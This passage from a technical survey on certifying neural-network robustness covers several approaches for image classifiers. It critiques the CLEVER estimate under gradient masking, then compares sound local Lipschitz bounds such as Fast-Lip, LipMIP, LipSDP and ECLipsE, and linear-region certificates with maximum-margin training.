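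On some smaller networks, even the average score exceeded the average attack distance. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the runner-up class as target, the score averaged 0.599 and the attack distance 0.262. This network has softplus units, so Hein and Andriushchenko's formula would have given a proved radius. The average score was also too large for all three targets on an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose output is capped at a fixed value.

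The score does not rank networks reliably either. With random targets, ResNet-50 ranks first and Inception-v3 last by attack distance, but the scores put them in the opposite order. For ℓ∞ perturbations on the ImageNet networks, the score never exceeded the attack distance, but it averaged only 0.001 to 0.003, while the better of two attacks needed 0.006 to 0.015.

CLEVER did far better than an older estimator by Wood and Zhang, which fits an extreme value distribution to the slopes between pairs of sampled points. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with random targets, the older method gave an average of 2.5, compared with 0.15 for CLEVER and 0.37 for the attack. This is probably because the line between two random points in high dimension is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is a small fraction of the gradient norm.

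Weng and colleagues interpret the small ℓ2 gap between score and attack as a sign that the attack is nearly optimal, but it could equally mean that the sampling missed the steepest points. A ball of radius 5 reaches far beyond the decision boundary, and the true maximum slope over a ball that large would normally certify much less than the true distance. In the parabola example it certifies 0.75/11 ≈ 0.07, about a seventh of the true distance.

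### Goodfellow's objection

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed how a classifier can defeat the sampling. Any vulnerable network can be modified to round each pixel to one of 255 levels before processing the image. This barely changes the image or the network's vulnerability. But the rounding function is constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. The sampled gradients are therefore all zero, and CLEVER treats the classifier as constant throughout the ball.

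A staircase is not Lipschitz continuous, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous with a very large constant. Theorem 2.1 would correctly certify only a tiny radius for this function. As the ramps become narrower, the probability that any sample lands on one goes to zero. For 512,000 samples around an ImageNet image to be likely to miss every ramp, the ramps would have to fill well under one part in 77 billion of each step, since each sample has 150,528 pixel values that could land on one. The construction is extreme, but it proves that no fixed number of samples is enough for all Lipschitz functions.

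The objection also applies in practice, because computers store numbers with finite precision, so every computed function is either constant or changes in jumps. Sigmoid units inside a network can saturate until their gradient rounds to zero, which has the same effect as the staircase even if no one intended it. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed. Goodfellow cautions against treating an estimate of a bound as a bound.

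### The reply and what it settles

Weng and colleagues answered in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know what happens to the input. A designer who knows about the staircase can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues had developed to break defences of this type. The network still applies the rounding h when it computes its class scores. During backpropagation, BPDA treats h as the identity function, because h(x) ≈ x, and so obtains the gradient of the underlying network at h(x).

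They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet for ImageNet with two transformations, a reduction from eight to three bits per colour channel and JPEG compression. The staircase argument might suggest that the scores would rise, but they fell by 19% to 28%, for example from 0.356 to 0.262 for bit reduction with random targets. The reply therefore settles a narrower point, that a known transformation of this kind need not inflate the score.

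A score computed with BPDA applies to the underlying network, not to the network with rounding. Suppose h rounds a pixel down to a multiple of 0.125, the pixel is at 0.115, and the underlying margin is 0.1 − z for a rounded value z. The pixel rounds to 0, so the margin is 0.1, and since the slope is 1, the score is also 0.1. Raising the pixel by 0.01 changes its rounded value to 0.125 and the margin to −0.025. The score is therefore ten times the true distance, even though the estimate of the underlying slope is exact.

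The rest of the reply is less convincing. Weng and colleagues avoid saturation in the final layer by using the logits, but Goodfellow was also concerned about units inside the network. They also say the objection is about attackers who estimate gradients from small changes in the output, but the staircase has a zero gradient under backpropagation too, which is why they need BPDA. Random sampling may well escape a small patch of misleading gradients around the input, as they argue, but not masking that extends over the whole ball. Their claim that the concerns "can be safely eliminated" therefore holds at most for masking that the user knows about and can remove.

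The other extension, second-order CLEVER, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to sampled curvatures and puts the result into the curvature formula. On a CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, the first-order and second-order scores averaged 0.049 and 0.036 for random targets, where attacks needed perturbations of 0.264. For the runner-up class, the scores averaged 0.024 and 0.026, and attacks needed 0.101. Weng and colleagues conclude that the two scores agree, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because both depend on random points that can miss the same narrow region.

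### An estimate and a sound bound

A sound bound on the local Lipschitz constant can be very loose, but it never makes the radius too large. CLEVER's estimate of the radius can be too large or too small, and which one cannot be determined from the output.

More computing power would not close this gap. Suppose a proved limit on how fast the gradient changes let each sample bound the gradient throughout a ball of half the original radius. Covering the original ball would still take at least 2^784 samples, about 10^236, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and halving the radius therefore divides the volume by 2^784.

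Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it gives a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. It estimates the probability of a class under noise, and standard statistical methods can bound the error of that estimate without any assumption about the classifier. No similar bound exists for the maximum slope, because the samples can miss a small region where the slope is arbitrarily large.

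### Current use

CLEVER remains available in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that began at IBM. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, correctly describe it as an estimate of a lower bound. The library's current documentation, *art.metrics*, lists one function for a chosen target class and another for all other classes. The user sets the radius, the norm and the number and size of the batches. By default, the functions draw all batches from a pool ten times the batch size. With 1,024 points per batch, 500 batches therefore reuse 10,240 points instead of sampling 512,000, so their maxima lack the independence that the statistical argument requires.

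In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues call such methods scalable and often accurate in practice, but state that they "do not provide formal certificates". Recent papers are not always so careful about what the score is. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), for example, introduces CLEVER as work on tighter upper bounds for the local constant.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses CLEVER as a benchmark for its own robustness measure on four CIFAR-10 networks, including a vision transformer. It equates the CLEVER score with the gradient norm and treats lower values as better, whereas the original score is a distance, for which higher is better. Its CLEVER scores, from 1.11 for VGG16 to 2.93 for DenseNet121, are therefore not comparable with the original ones.

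Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list CLEVER among "certified robustness metrics", but the value they compute is the average distance between 100 samples of the same class. Their formula contains no gradient or margin, so it gives the same value for every classifier they compare.

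## Computing sound bounds on the local constant of deep networks

A sound bound must hold at every point of the ball, including the narrow steep regions that random samples can miss. The exact local constant would give the largest radius that Theorem 2.1 allows, but no efficient algorithm is likely to compute it, or even approximate it closely, for every network.

### What efficient algorithms cannot do

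Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard. In the same year, Weng and colleagues ruled out good polynomial-time approximations of the minimal ℓ1 adversarial distance. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and any c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the local constant of every ReLU network within a factor of about d^(1−c). Here d is the length of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons.

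Their proof links the Lipschitz constant to the size of the largest set of nodes in a graph with no two joined by an edge, which is one of the hardest quantities to approximate. It assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is true, any fast method that is always sound must return a bound nearly d times too large on some networks, and the margin divided by the bound shrinks by the same factor. Those networks may be very different from trained image classifiers, so useful bounds remain possible in practice.

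### From neuron ranges to a bound on the gradient

Inside a linear region, the gradient of a ReLU network depends only on which ReLUs are active. Weng and colleagues used this fact in Fast-Lip, which they published together with their hardness theorem, and Zhang and colleagues refined the method in RecurJac. The common scheme has four steps:

1. Bound the input of every ReLU over the whole ball, layer by layer.
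2. Mark a ReLU as always active if its lower limit is above 0, as always inactive if its upper limit is below 0, and otherwise as undecided.
3. Compute a range for every derivative, again layer by layer. An active ReLU leaves the range unchanged and an inactive one sets it to 0. An undecided ReLU multiplies the derivative by an unknown slope between 0 and 1.
4. Take the largest absolute value that each entry of the gradient can have, and compute the dual norm of the result.

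One can bound the margin f_c − f_j directly by subtracting row j of the last weight matrix from row c and using the difference as the last layer of a single-output network.

A network with two inputs and three ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand. The first hidden layer has two units and the second has one:

z_1 = x_1 + x_2, z_2 = x_1 − x_2, z_3 = max(0, z_1) − max(0, z_2), g = 2 − max(0, z_3).

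At the input (0.8, 0.5), z_1 is 1.3, z_2 is 0.3, z_3 is 1 and the margin g is 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size R can change z_1 and z_2 by up to 2R. The simplest way to bound z_3 is interval arithmetic, which combines the lowest possible first term with the highest possible second term, and the highest possible first term with the lowest possible second term.

| R | Range of z_1 | Range of z_2 | Range of z_3 | Undecided units |
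|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.7 | −0.1 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.9 | −0.3 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 1.9 | 2 and 3 |

For R = 0.1, every unit is active throughout the ball, so the margin there is 2 − 2x_2. Its gradient is (0, −2), which has ℓ1 norm 2, and the bound is exact.

For R = 0.2, unit 2 has an unknown slope s between 0 and 1, and the gradient is (−(1 − s), −(1 + s)). The first entry lies between −1 and 0 and the second between −2 and −1, so step 4 gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3. The true constant is still 2, because (1 − s) + (1 + s) equals 2 for every s. The bound is larger because it uses s = 0 in the first entry and s = 1 in the second.

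The bound stays at 3 for somewhat larger balls, so the certified radius is 1/3. The product of the layers' ℓ∞ norms is 2 · 2 · 1 = 4, which certifies a radius of 0.25. The true distance to the decision boundary is 0.5, and the input (1, 1) attains it.

### Why undecided neurons multiply

In the first layer, the range of a unit's input widens in proportion to R, so a larger ball leaves more units undecided. The range also depends on which norm measures the perturbation. For example, if a unit on MNIST has 784 weights of size 0.05, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.1 can change its input by at most 0.14, but an ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size can change it by up to 3.9.

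Errors in earlier layers also carry over to later ones. At R = 0.3 in the example, interval arithmetic leaves unit 3 undecided, although z_3 never falls below 0.4 in the ball. The calculation combines the lowest value of unit 1 with the highest value of unit 2, but no single input produces both. Wide ranges in one layer therefore create undecided units in the next, and the wide output ranges of those units create more in the layer after that.

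Linear bounds reduce this effect because they keep track of the shared inputs. For R = 0.3, the straight line 0.75z_2 + 0.225 lies on or above max(0, z_2) over the whole range from −0.3 to 0.9. Unit 1 is active, so

z_3 ≥ z_1 − 0.75z_2 − 0.225 = 0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2 − 0.225.

The right-hand side is at least 0.25 in the ball, which proves that unit 3 is active.

If the ball is large enough, every ReLU in the first layer becomes undecided, except those whose weights are all zero. The local method then restricts the possible slopes little more than a global one does.

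### Exact computation

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the constant exactly using mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each undecided ReLU gets such a variable. One set of constraints ties the variable to the sign of the ReLU's input, and another multiplies the derivative by the variable. The same variable appears wherever the ReLU affects the gradient, so the program cannot use s = 0 in one entry and s = 1 in another, as step 4 did.

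An exact method must also handle the points where a ReLU has no derivative. The function 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But PyTorch sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule gives valid generalised gradients for almost all choices of weights. They also prove that, for every Lipschitz function, the largest norm of a generalised gradient equals the Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues restate this second result only for convex functions, which would exclude most neural networks.

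The exact values make it possible to measure the errors of other methods. The next table compares average results for two kinds of small network. The first kind has three hidden layers of 20 units and separates the MNIST digits 1 and 7. Its results are for ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. The second kind uses artificial data with ten inputs, and its results are for the whole unit cube.

| Method | Result | Time, MNIST | Error, MNIST | Error, artificial data |
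|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 21 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0% | 0% |
| LipMIP without the 0-or-1 restriction | sound bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | sound bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | sound bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
| Product of layer norms | sound bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

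A slope that is 63% too large reduces the quotient of margin and slope to 61% of its correct value, a tolerable loss for a calculation that takes two milliseconds. CLEVER's error of −37% would make the quotient 59% too large, so the resulting radius could be false. On the artificial data, the region is much larger and probably leaves most ReLUs undecided, which would explain why the errors of the local methods increase so much. LipSDP, a global method based on semidefinite programming, does better on that data. On MNIST it loses accuracy because it ignores the small region and because it bounds the ℓ2 constant, which then has to be converted to another norm.

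Jordan and Dimakis also found that the errors of the faster methods grew as networks trained, so evaluating a method on random weights can make it look better than it is on trained networks. In another experiment, penalising large weights gave a larger Lipschitz constant than no penalty. This effect is hard to discover with a loose bound because the bound itself changes during training.

The running time of LipMIP rises quickly with network size. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, ran it on small fully connected networks with 16 inputs. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, it found the exact constant, 12.13, in 16 seconds. With 64 neurons, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds. Stopping the solver early still gives a sound bound, but the bound after 1,000 seconds was 103, while Shi and colleagues'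 own method reached 16.3 in 14 seconds.

### Linear propagation and branching

Shi and colleagues apply linear bounds to the derivatives as well as to the neurons' inputs. They treat the calculation of the gradient norm as a second network attached to the first and replace its non-linear parts with linear upper and lower bounds.

In the three-ReLU example, this removes the entire error. Neither entry of the gradient is ever positive, so the ℓ1 norm is the negative of their sum. Summing the entries before bounding the slopes cancels the contributions of unit 2 and gives a bound of 2 instead of 3. This holds for every R up to 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5, which is the true distance.

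The difficult case is an undecided ReLU with an incoming derivative J of unknown sign. Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and s is the ReLU's slope. RecurJac replaces the product J·s by the fixed range from −1.5 to 1.5. Shi and colleagues instead use

0.5J − 0.75 ≤ J·s ≤ 0.5J + 0.75.

The gap between the limits is 1.5 instead of 3. If J is 1.5, for example, the new limits are 0 and 1.5, which are exact. Shi and colleagues prove that no other linear bounds are tighter. When J has a known sign, RecurJac already uses the best linear bounds for this step.

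The method can also branch on an undecided neuron, treating it as active in one case and inactive in the other. It bounds each case and takes the larger bound. Splitting unit 2 in the example gives the gradients (0, −2) and (−1, −1), both with norm 2, so even the entry-by-entry method becomes exact. Since k undecided neurons can lead to 2^k cases, Shi and colleagues split the neurons they expect to improve the bound most. They stop after 60 seconds, but the bound is sound at any stopping point.

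The next table gives their average bounds for ℓ∞ perturbations on 100 test images, without branching. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear propagation | Time for linear propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
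| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.0 million | 30 s |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers, convolutional | 1.5 million | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 s |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

On the fully connected MNIST network, RecurJac took only 0.2 seconds, and branching lowered the best bound from 688 to 397. On the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branching lowered it only from 5,473 to 5,459, presumably because this network had far more undecided neurons than the method could split in that time. RecurJac's original program could not handle the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues computed its bounds for them with their own software.

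The bound of 25,096 is 3,500 times smaller than the product of norms, but it is still too large for a useful certificate. It limits how fast a single score can change, and the difference between two scores can change twice as fast. A margin of 10 would therefore certify an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0002, about a twentieth of one of the 255 brightness steps of a digital image.

### Semidefinite bounds

The methods so far bound ranges of slopes and derivatives. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two inputs directly. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs and Δf the difference between the outputs. For neuron r, let Δv_r be the difference between the values before the activation function and Δz_r the difference after it. If the activation function has a slope between α_r and β_r, then Δz_r lies between α_rΔv_r and β_rΔv_r, and therefore

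(Δz_r − α_rΔv_r)(Δz_r − β_rΔv_r) ≤ 0.

LipSDP looks for non-negative weights λ_r and the largest number F such that

‖Δx‖² + Σ_r λ_r (Δz_r − α_rΔv_r)(Δz_r − β_rΔv_r) ≥ F·‖Δf‖²

for all values of Δx and the Δz_r. The sum is never positive for real pairs of inputs, so ‖Δx‖² ≥ F·‖Δf‖², and 1/√F is a sound bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. Every Δv_r is a linear function of the differences in the previous layer. Both sides are therefore quadratic, and the condition says that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Maximising F under this condition is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

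For the earlier network with two identical softplus units that cancel, the product of norms gave a global bound of 2, and Hein and Andriushchenko's pairwise formula gave 1.41 for a very large ball. LipSDP gives 1 with slopes between 0 and 1. In the ball of radius 1, where the slopes lie between 0.269 and 0.731, it gives 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.46. Only the width of the slope range matters, because subtracting the common minimum slope from both units does not change their difference. The true constant is 0, but LipSDP does not require the two slopes to be equal.

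Accurate slope limits matter for global bounds too. Luo and colleagues point out that published work has used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the sigmoid, although the correct value is 1/4. This mistake alone makes a product bound for a network with five sigmoid layers 1,024 times too large.

Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, add constraints that describe the ReLU more accurately than slope limits do. They also derive a test that can confirm that the computed bound equals the true local constant. Their programs become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the input. They delete ReLUs that stay inactive throughout the ball and merge those that stay active, which are linear there, into the next layer. The saving disappears as the ball grows and more ReLUs can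 be either active or inactive within it.

### Solving the program layer by layer

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, reduce computation time by replacing the single large semidefinite program with a sequence of small ones, and they narrow the slope limits along the way. LipSDP's running time increases steeply with depth. On networks with 60 neurons per layer, it took 3.8 seconds for five layers and 417 seconds for 25. Xu and Sivaranjani describe this growth as exponential, although semidefinite programs take polynomial time.

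Their algorithm goes through the layers in order, and at layer i the matrix M_{i−1} holds what it needs from the earlier layers. Each diagonal entry of W_i M_{i−1}⁻¹ W_iᵀ, where W_i is the layer's weight matrix, is the square of a sound Lipschitz constant from the network's input to one neuron. Multiplying that constant by R bounds how far the neuron's input can move from its value at the centre of the ball. This range determines the neuron's slope limits. The algorithm then solves a small semidefinite program to get the weights λ_r and computes M_i for the next layer. In the first layer, M_0 is the identity matrix and the bound is R‖u_r‖_2, the same one that Hein and Andriushchenko used.

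Of the three versions, "Acc" chooses a separate λ for each neuron, "Fast" uses a single λ per layer, and "CF" replaces the small programs with a closed formula. The proofs require correct slope limits, but the formula printed for tanh can give a maximum slope that is too low. It uses the slope at the end of the range nearer to zero. For a range from −1 to 2 this gives 0.42, although the slope at 0 is 1. The experiments do not use tanh.

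The following results are for random ReLU networks with five inputs, 60 neurons per layer and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.

| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 25 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 2,694 | – | 106,596 | – |
| LipSDP, global | 1.6 | 211 s | 7.9 | 417 s |
| ECLipsE, global and layer by layer | 4.8 | 37 s | 34.2 | 44 s |
| Acc | 3.8 | 55 s | 0.002 | 36 s |
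| Fast | 4.7 | 23 s | 26.9 | 34 s |
| CF | 22.6 | 0.3 s | 206 | 0.3 s |

Choosing the weights one layer at a time loses accuracy, as the two global semidefinite methods show. With 25 layers, local information outweighs this loss by a factor of thousands, but with 20 layers it does not make up for the loss.

Results were similarly mixed for larger networks. Xu and Sivaranjani tested networks with up to 70 layers of 120 neurons, where they had to split LipSDP's problem into blocks of ten layers and multiply the resulting bounds. With 60 layers of 120 neurons, Acc gave a bound of 0.00000009 and the split LipSDP gave 360. With 50 layers of the same width, Acc gave 37,259 and the split LipSDP gave 48,750. With 60 layers of 60 neurons, LipSDP's bound of 25 was better than Acc's 55. Acc took between about 2 and 24 minutes per network.

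Local information can disappear abruptly as the radius of the ball changes. One example is a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons and leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative inputs. Its product of norms is 31 billion. The gradient norm at the centre of the ball is 0.0015, and no sound bound can be smaller than this.

| R | Acc | Fast | CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938,200 | 1.8 million | 18 million |
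| 1/5 | 84,710 | 660,300 | 12 million |
| 1/25 | 0.0090 | 67,540 | 6.0 million |
| 1/125 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 2.7 million |
| 1/625 | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 1.3 million |
| 1/3125 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.6 million |

The Acc bound grows by a factor of about nine million between R = 1/25 and R = 1/5, as expected if undecided neurons in the early layers widen the ranges in all later ones. Fast has slightly looser ranges, and its bound jumps at a radius five times smaller. The Acc bound rises slightly from 0.0021 to 0.0022 as the ball shrinks, but this is harmless because a bound for a larger ball also holds for every smaller ball with the same centre.

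On MNIST, local bounds lose their advantage once the radius exceeds a very small value. For an ordinarily trained network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, the Fast bounds were roughly 15 to 21 at R = 1/256, about 70 to 74 at R = 1/16, and practically constant at 78.7 from R = 1/8 upwards. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 1/8 can change a single pixel by at most an eighth of the brightness scale. Singla and Feizi certified MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, where local slope limits would probably not improve the bound for this network.

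Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certificates for a network they had trained with a gradient penalty. They divided the margin by √2 times the local bound, because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the whole output vector in the ℓ2 norm. The average certified radius was 6.1 times the one from the product of norms. This factor reflects the benefits of both the semidefinite method and the smaller region, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's comparison of local and global bounds.

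### How large a network can be

Exact computation is practical for networks with a few dozen neurons per layer. Linear propagation scales to six-layer convolutional networks on TinyImageNet, taking about two minutes per image. Xu and Sivaranjani showed that the layer-by-layer semidefinite method can handle 8,400 neurons, but only with five inputs. Their image experiments used 384 hidden neurons.

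*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020) presents a simpler method that works on a full ImageNet classifier. It bounds each layer separately and combines the results into a bound for the whole network. Avant and Morgansen applied it to AlexNet, for which Szegedy and colleagues had computed the first global bound, and obtained smaller values than the product of spectral norms, especially for small perturbations.

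Their follow-up, *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), shows where the gain comes from. If a ReLU's input is y_0 at the centre of the ball and at most ȳ elsewhere, its output changes by at most

r = [max(0, ȳ) − max(0, y_0)] / (ȳ − y_0)

times the change in its input. For y_0 = −1 and ȳ = 1, this factor is 0.5, although the ReLU is undecided and its slope reaches 1.

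Shi and colleagues object that such a constant compares points only with the centre of the ball, so it does not bound the change between two arbitrary points. This limits other uses of Lipschitz constants, but a robustness certificate needs only the comparison with the centre. The more serious weakness is that errors in the separate layer bounds compound with depth, as they do in the global product.

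## Certificates from the linear regions of ReLU networks

If no ReLU switches within a ball around the input, the network is exactly linear there. A linear approximation then has no error inside the ball, whereas bounding the error for a smooth function requires a bound on its curvature. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) used this exact linearity in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* to build a robustness certificate, along with a training method that increases the certified radius.

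### Two distances

The linear region of an input x is the set of all inputs at which the same ReLUs are active as at x. Within it, the input of every neuron r is a linear function, z_r(x + δ) = z_r(x) + ⟨v_r, δ⟩, where v_r is its gradient at x. The region ends where one of these functions reaches zero. Each neuron therefore contributes one hyperplane, and the region is a convex polytope. By Hölder's inequality, the distance from x to the nearest hyperplane is

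d_B = min_r |z_r(x)| / ‖v_r‖_q.

For neurons in later layers, the hyperplanes are correct only while the earlier neurons keep their states. The distance d_B is still valid, because any point less than d_B from the input lies on the original side of every first-layer hyperplane. The formulas for the second layer therefore hold at that point, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

The second distance runs from x to the decision boundary of the local linear function:

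d_D = min_{j≠c} [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q.

The smaller of the two distances is a valid certified radius. If d_D is smaller, the nearest point on the linear function's decision boundary lies inside the region, where the linear function and the network agree, so d_D is exactly the minimal adversarial distance. If d_B is smaller, the decision cannot change within d_B, but the minimal adversarial distance may be much larger.

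Theorem 2.1, extended to ReLU networks, gives the same radius when R = d_B. The slope is constant in that ball, so the denominator is a single gradient norm and needs no bound. The best choice of R certifies a radius at least as large, provided one can compute the slope over the larger ball.

The three-ReLU network from the previous section shows both cases. Its units are z_1 = x_1 + x_2, z_2 = x_1 − x_2 and z_3 = max(0, z_1) − max(0, z_2), and the margin is g = 2 − max(0, z_3). All units are active at both inputs below, so g = 2 − 2x_2 there. Distances are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

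| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | d_B | d_D | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| (1.5, 0.8) | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.2 (exact) |

At the first input the true distance is 0.5, and the entry-by-entry slope bound certified a radius of 1/3, so the region certificate is the weakest of the methods tried on this example. Croce and colleagues improve it by also examining the region on the other side of the nearest hyperplane. In this example, unit 2 is inactive in that region and g = 2 − x_1 − x_2. No point in the region within 0.5 of the input has a negative margin, and the next hyperplane is 0.5 away, so the radius rises to 0.5. They stop after five neighbouring regions. They also measure distances only to valid images, using Hein and Andriushchenko's algorithms for pixel limits, which raises the bounds by 20%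 on average.

### Why the regions are tiny

The distance d_B is a minimum over all neurons, so a single hyperplane close to the input makes it small. If the distances to N hyperplanes were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nearest would be 1/(N + 1) away on average. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that the average distance to the nearest region boundary in randomly initialised networks has a lower bound of this form, a constant divided by the number of neurons. In its experiments the distance stayed roughly constant during training. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound of the same order.

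Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured the ℓ2 distance from each of 10,000 test images to the boundary of its linear region, using an ordinary MNIST network with four hidden layers of 300 neurons. The median was 0.0006 and the maximum 0.0091. No two test images shared a region. On the ordinary MNIST networks of Croce and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed average perturbations of 0.70 to 1.03. The path to the decision boundary therefore probably crosses a great many regions, and examining five neighbouring regions hardly helps.

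### The maximum-margin regulariser

Croce and colleagues therefore train the network to have larger regions. Their maximum-margin regulariser (MMR) penalises both distances at each training point when they fall below chosen thresholds γ_B and γ_D:

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D).

In this formula, c is the correct class in d_D, so d_D is negative for a misclassified image and the penalty exceeds 1. With both thresholds at 0.3, the first input in the table has a penalty of 0.5, due entirely to its distance from the region boundary, and the second has a penalty of 1/3, due entirely to its distance from the decision boundary.

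In practice they average the first term over the k_B nearest region hyperplanes and the second over the k_D nearest decision hyperplanes, so that each update moves many of them. They add this average, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual cross-entropy loss. Training lasts 100 epochs, during which k_B falls linearly from 10% to 2% of the number of hidden neurons, while k_D equals the number of classes. The weight λ rises from a tenth of its final value to its full value over the first ten epochs. The best thresholds were usually 1.5 to 2 times the perturbation size used for evaluation.

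The region term matters most for certification. Adding it raised the average certified ℓ2 radius of a ten-layer network for German traffic signs from 0.12 to 0.64, with nearly the same test error. When a ReLU's hyperplane is far from an input, the ReLU keeps its state throughout a large ball around that input, which helps every certifier that is hampered by undecided neurons. On one MNIST network, the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images after ordinary training and certified practically none. After MMR training, it took 35 to 79 minutes and resolved at least 99.3% of the images.

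The published error rates rely on this side effect. Croce and colleagues computed them with Tjeng's solver and Wong and Kolter's convex relaxation because their own certificate was weaker. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, for example, their certificate gave an average radius of 0.22, or 0.29 when it included neighbouring regions, while the relaxation gave 0.69.

The next table compares training methods on a small convolutional network. The ℓ∞ perturbations have size 0.1 on the first two datasets, 4/255 on traffic signs and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ordinary test error followed by the certified error (100% minus the certified robust accuracy). Wong and Kolter's method trains on the bound from their relaxation, and Xiao and colleagues' method penalises undecided ReLUs.

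| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 / 100 | 9.5 / 100 | 7.1 / 99.5 | 24.6 / 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.8 / 100 | 11.5 / 73.0 | 6.8 / 81.0 | 27.0 / 88.5 |
| Wong and Kolter | 1.3 / 4.4 | 21.7 / 32.4 | 15.6 / 36.6 | 38.9 / 48.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1.3 / 5.7 | – | – | 38.9 / 54.1 |
| MMR | 1.7 / 6.0 | 14.5 / 33.6 | 13.3 / 49.6 | 34.6 / 61.0 |
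| MMR and adversarial | 1.2 / 3.6 | 14.5 / 30.7 | 14.9 / 38.4 | 35.4 / 54.2 |

On this network, the combination in the last row has lower ordinary test error than Wong and Kolter's training for ℓ∞ on all four datasets, but its certified error is lower on two and higher on the other two. The MNIST difference in certified error is eight of the 1,000 images tested. Croce and colleagues' description of the combination as better overall for ℓ∞ is therefore generous. For ℓ2 perturbations, Wong and Kolter's method usually did better. On a one-hidden-layer MNIST network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, its certified error was 5.2%, compared with 6.4% for the combination, 7.2% for Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient penalty and 16.9% for adversarial training.

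When the linear regions are large enough, the certificate often gives the exact distance. It did so for 12,596 of 12,630 test images on a one-hidden-layer network for traffic signs, so attacks can be compared with the true distances. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced perturbations at least 10% longer than necessary for 2,330 of the images, and it took almost ten times as long to run as the exact computation. But the share of exact distances was only about 10% on Fashion-MNIST, at most 0.2% on MNIST, and practically zero for every convolutional network.

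### The price in accuracy

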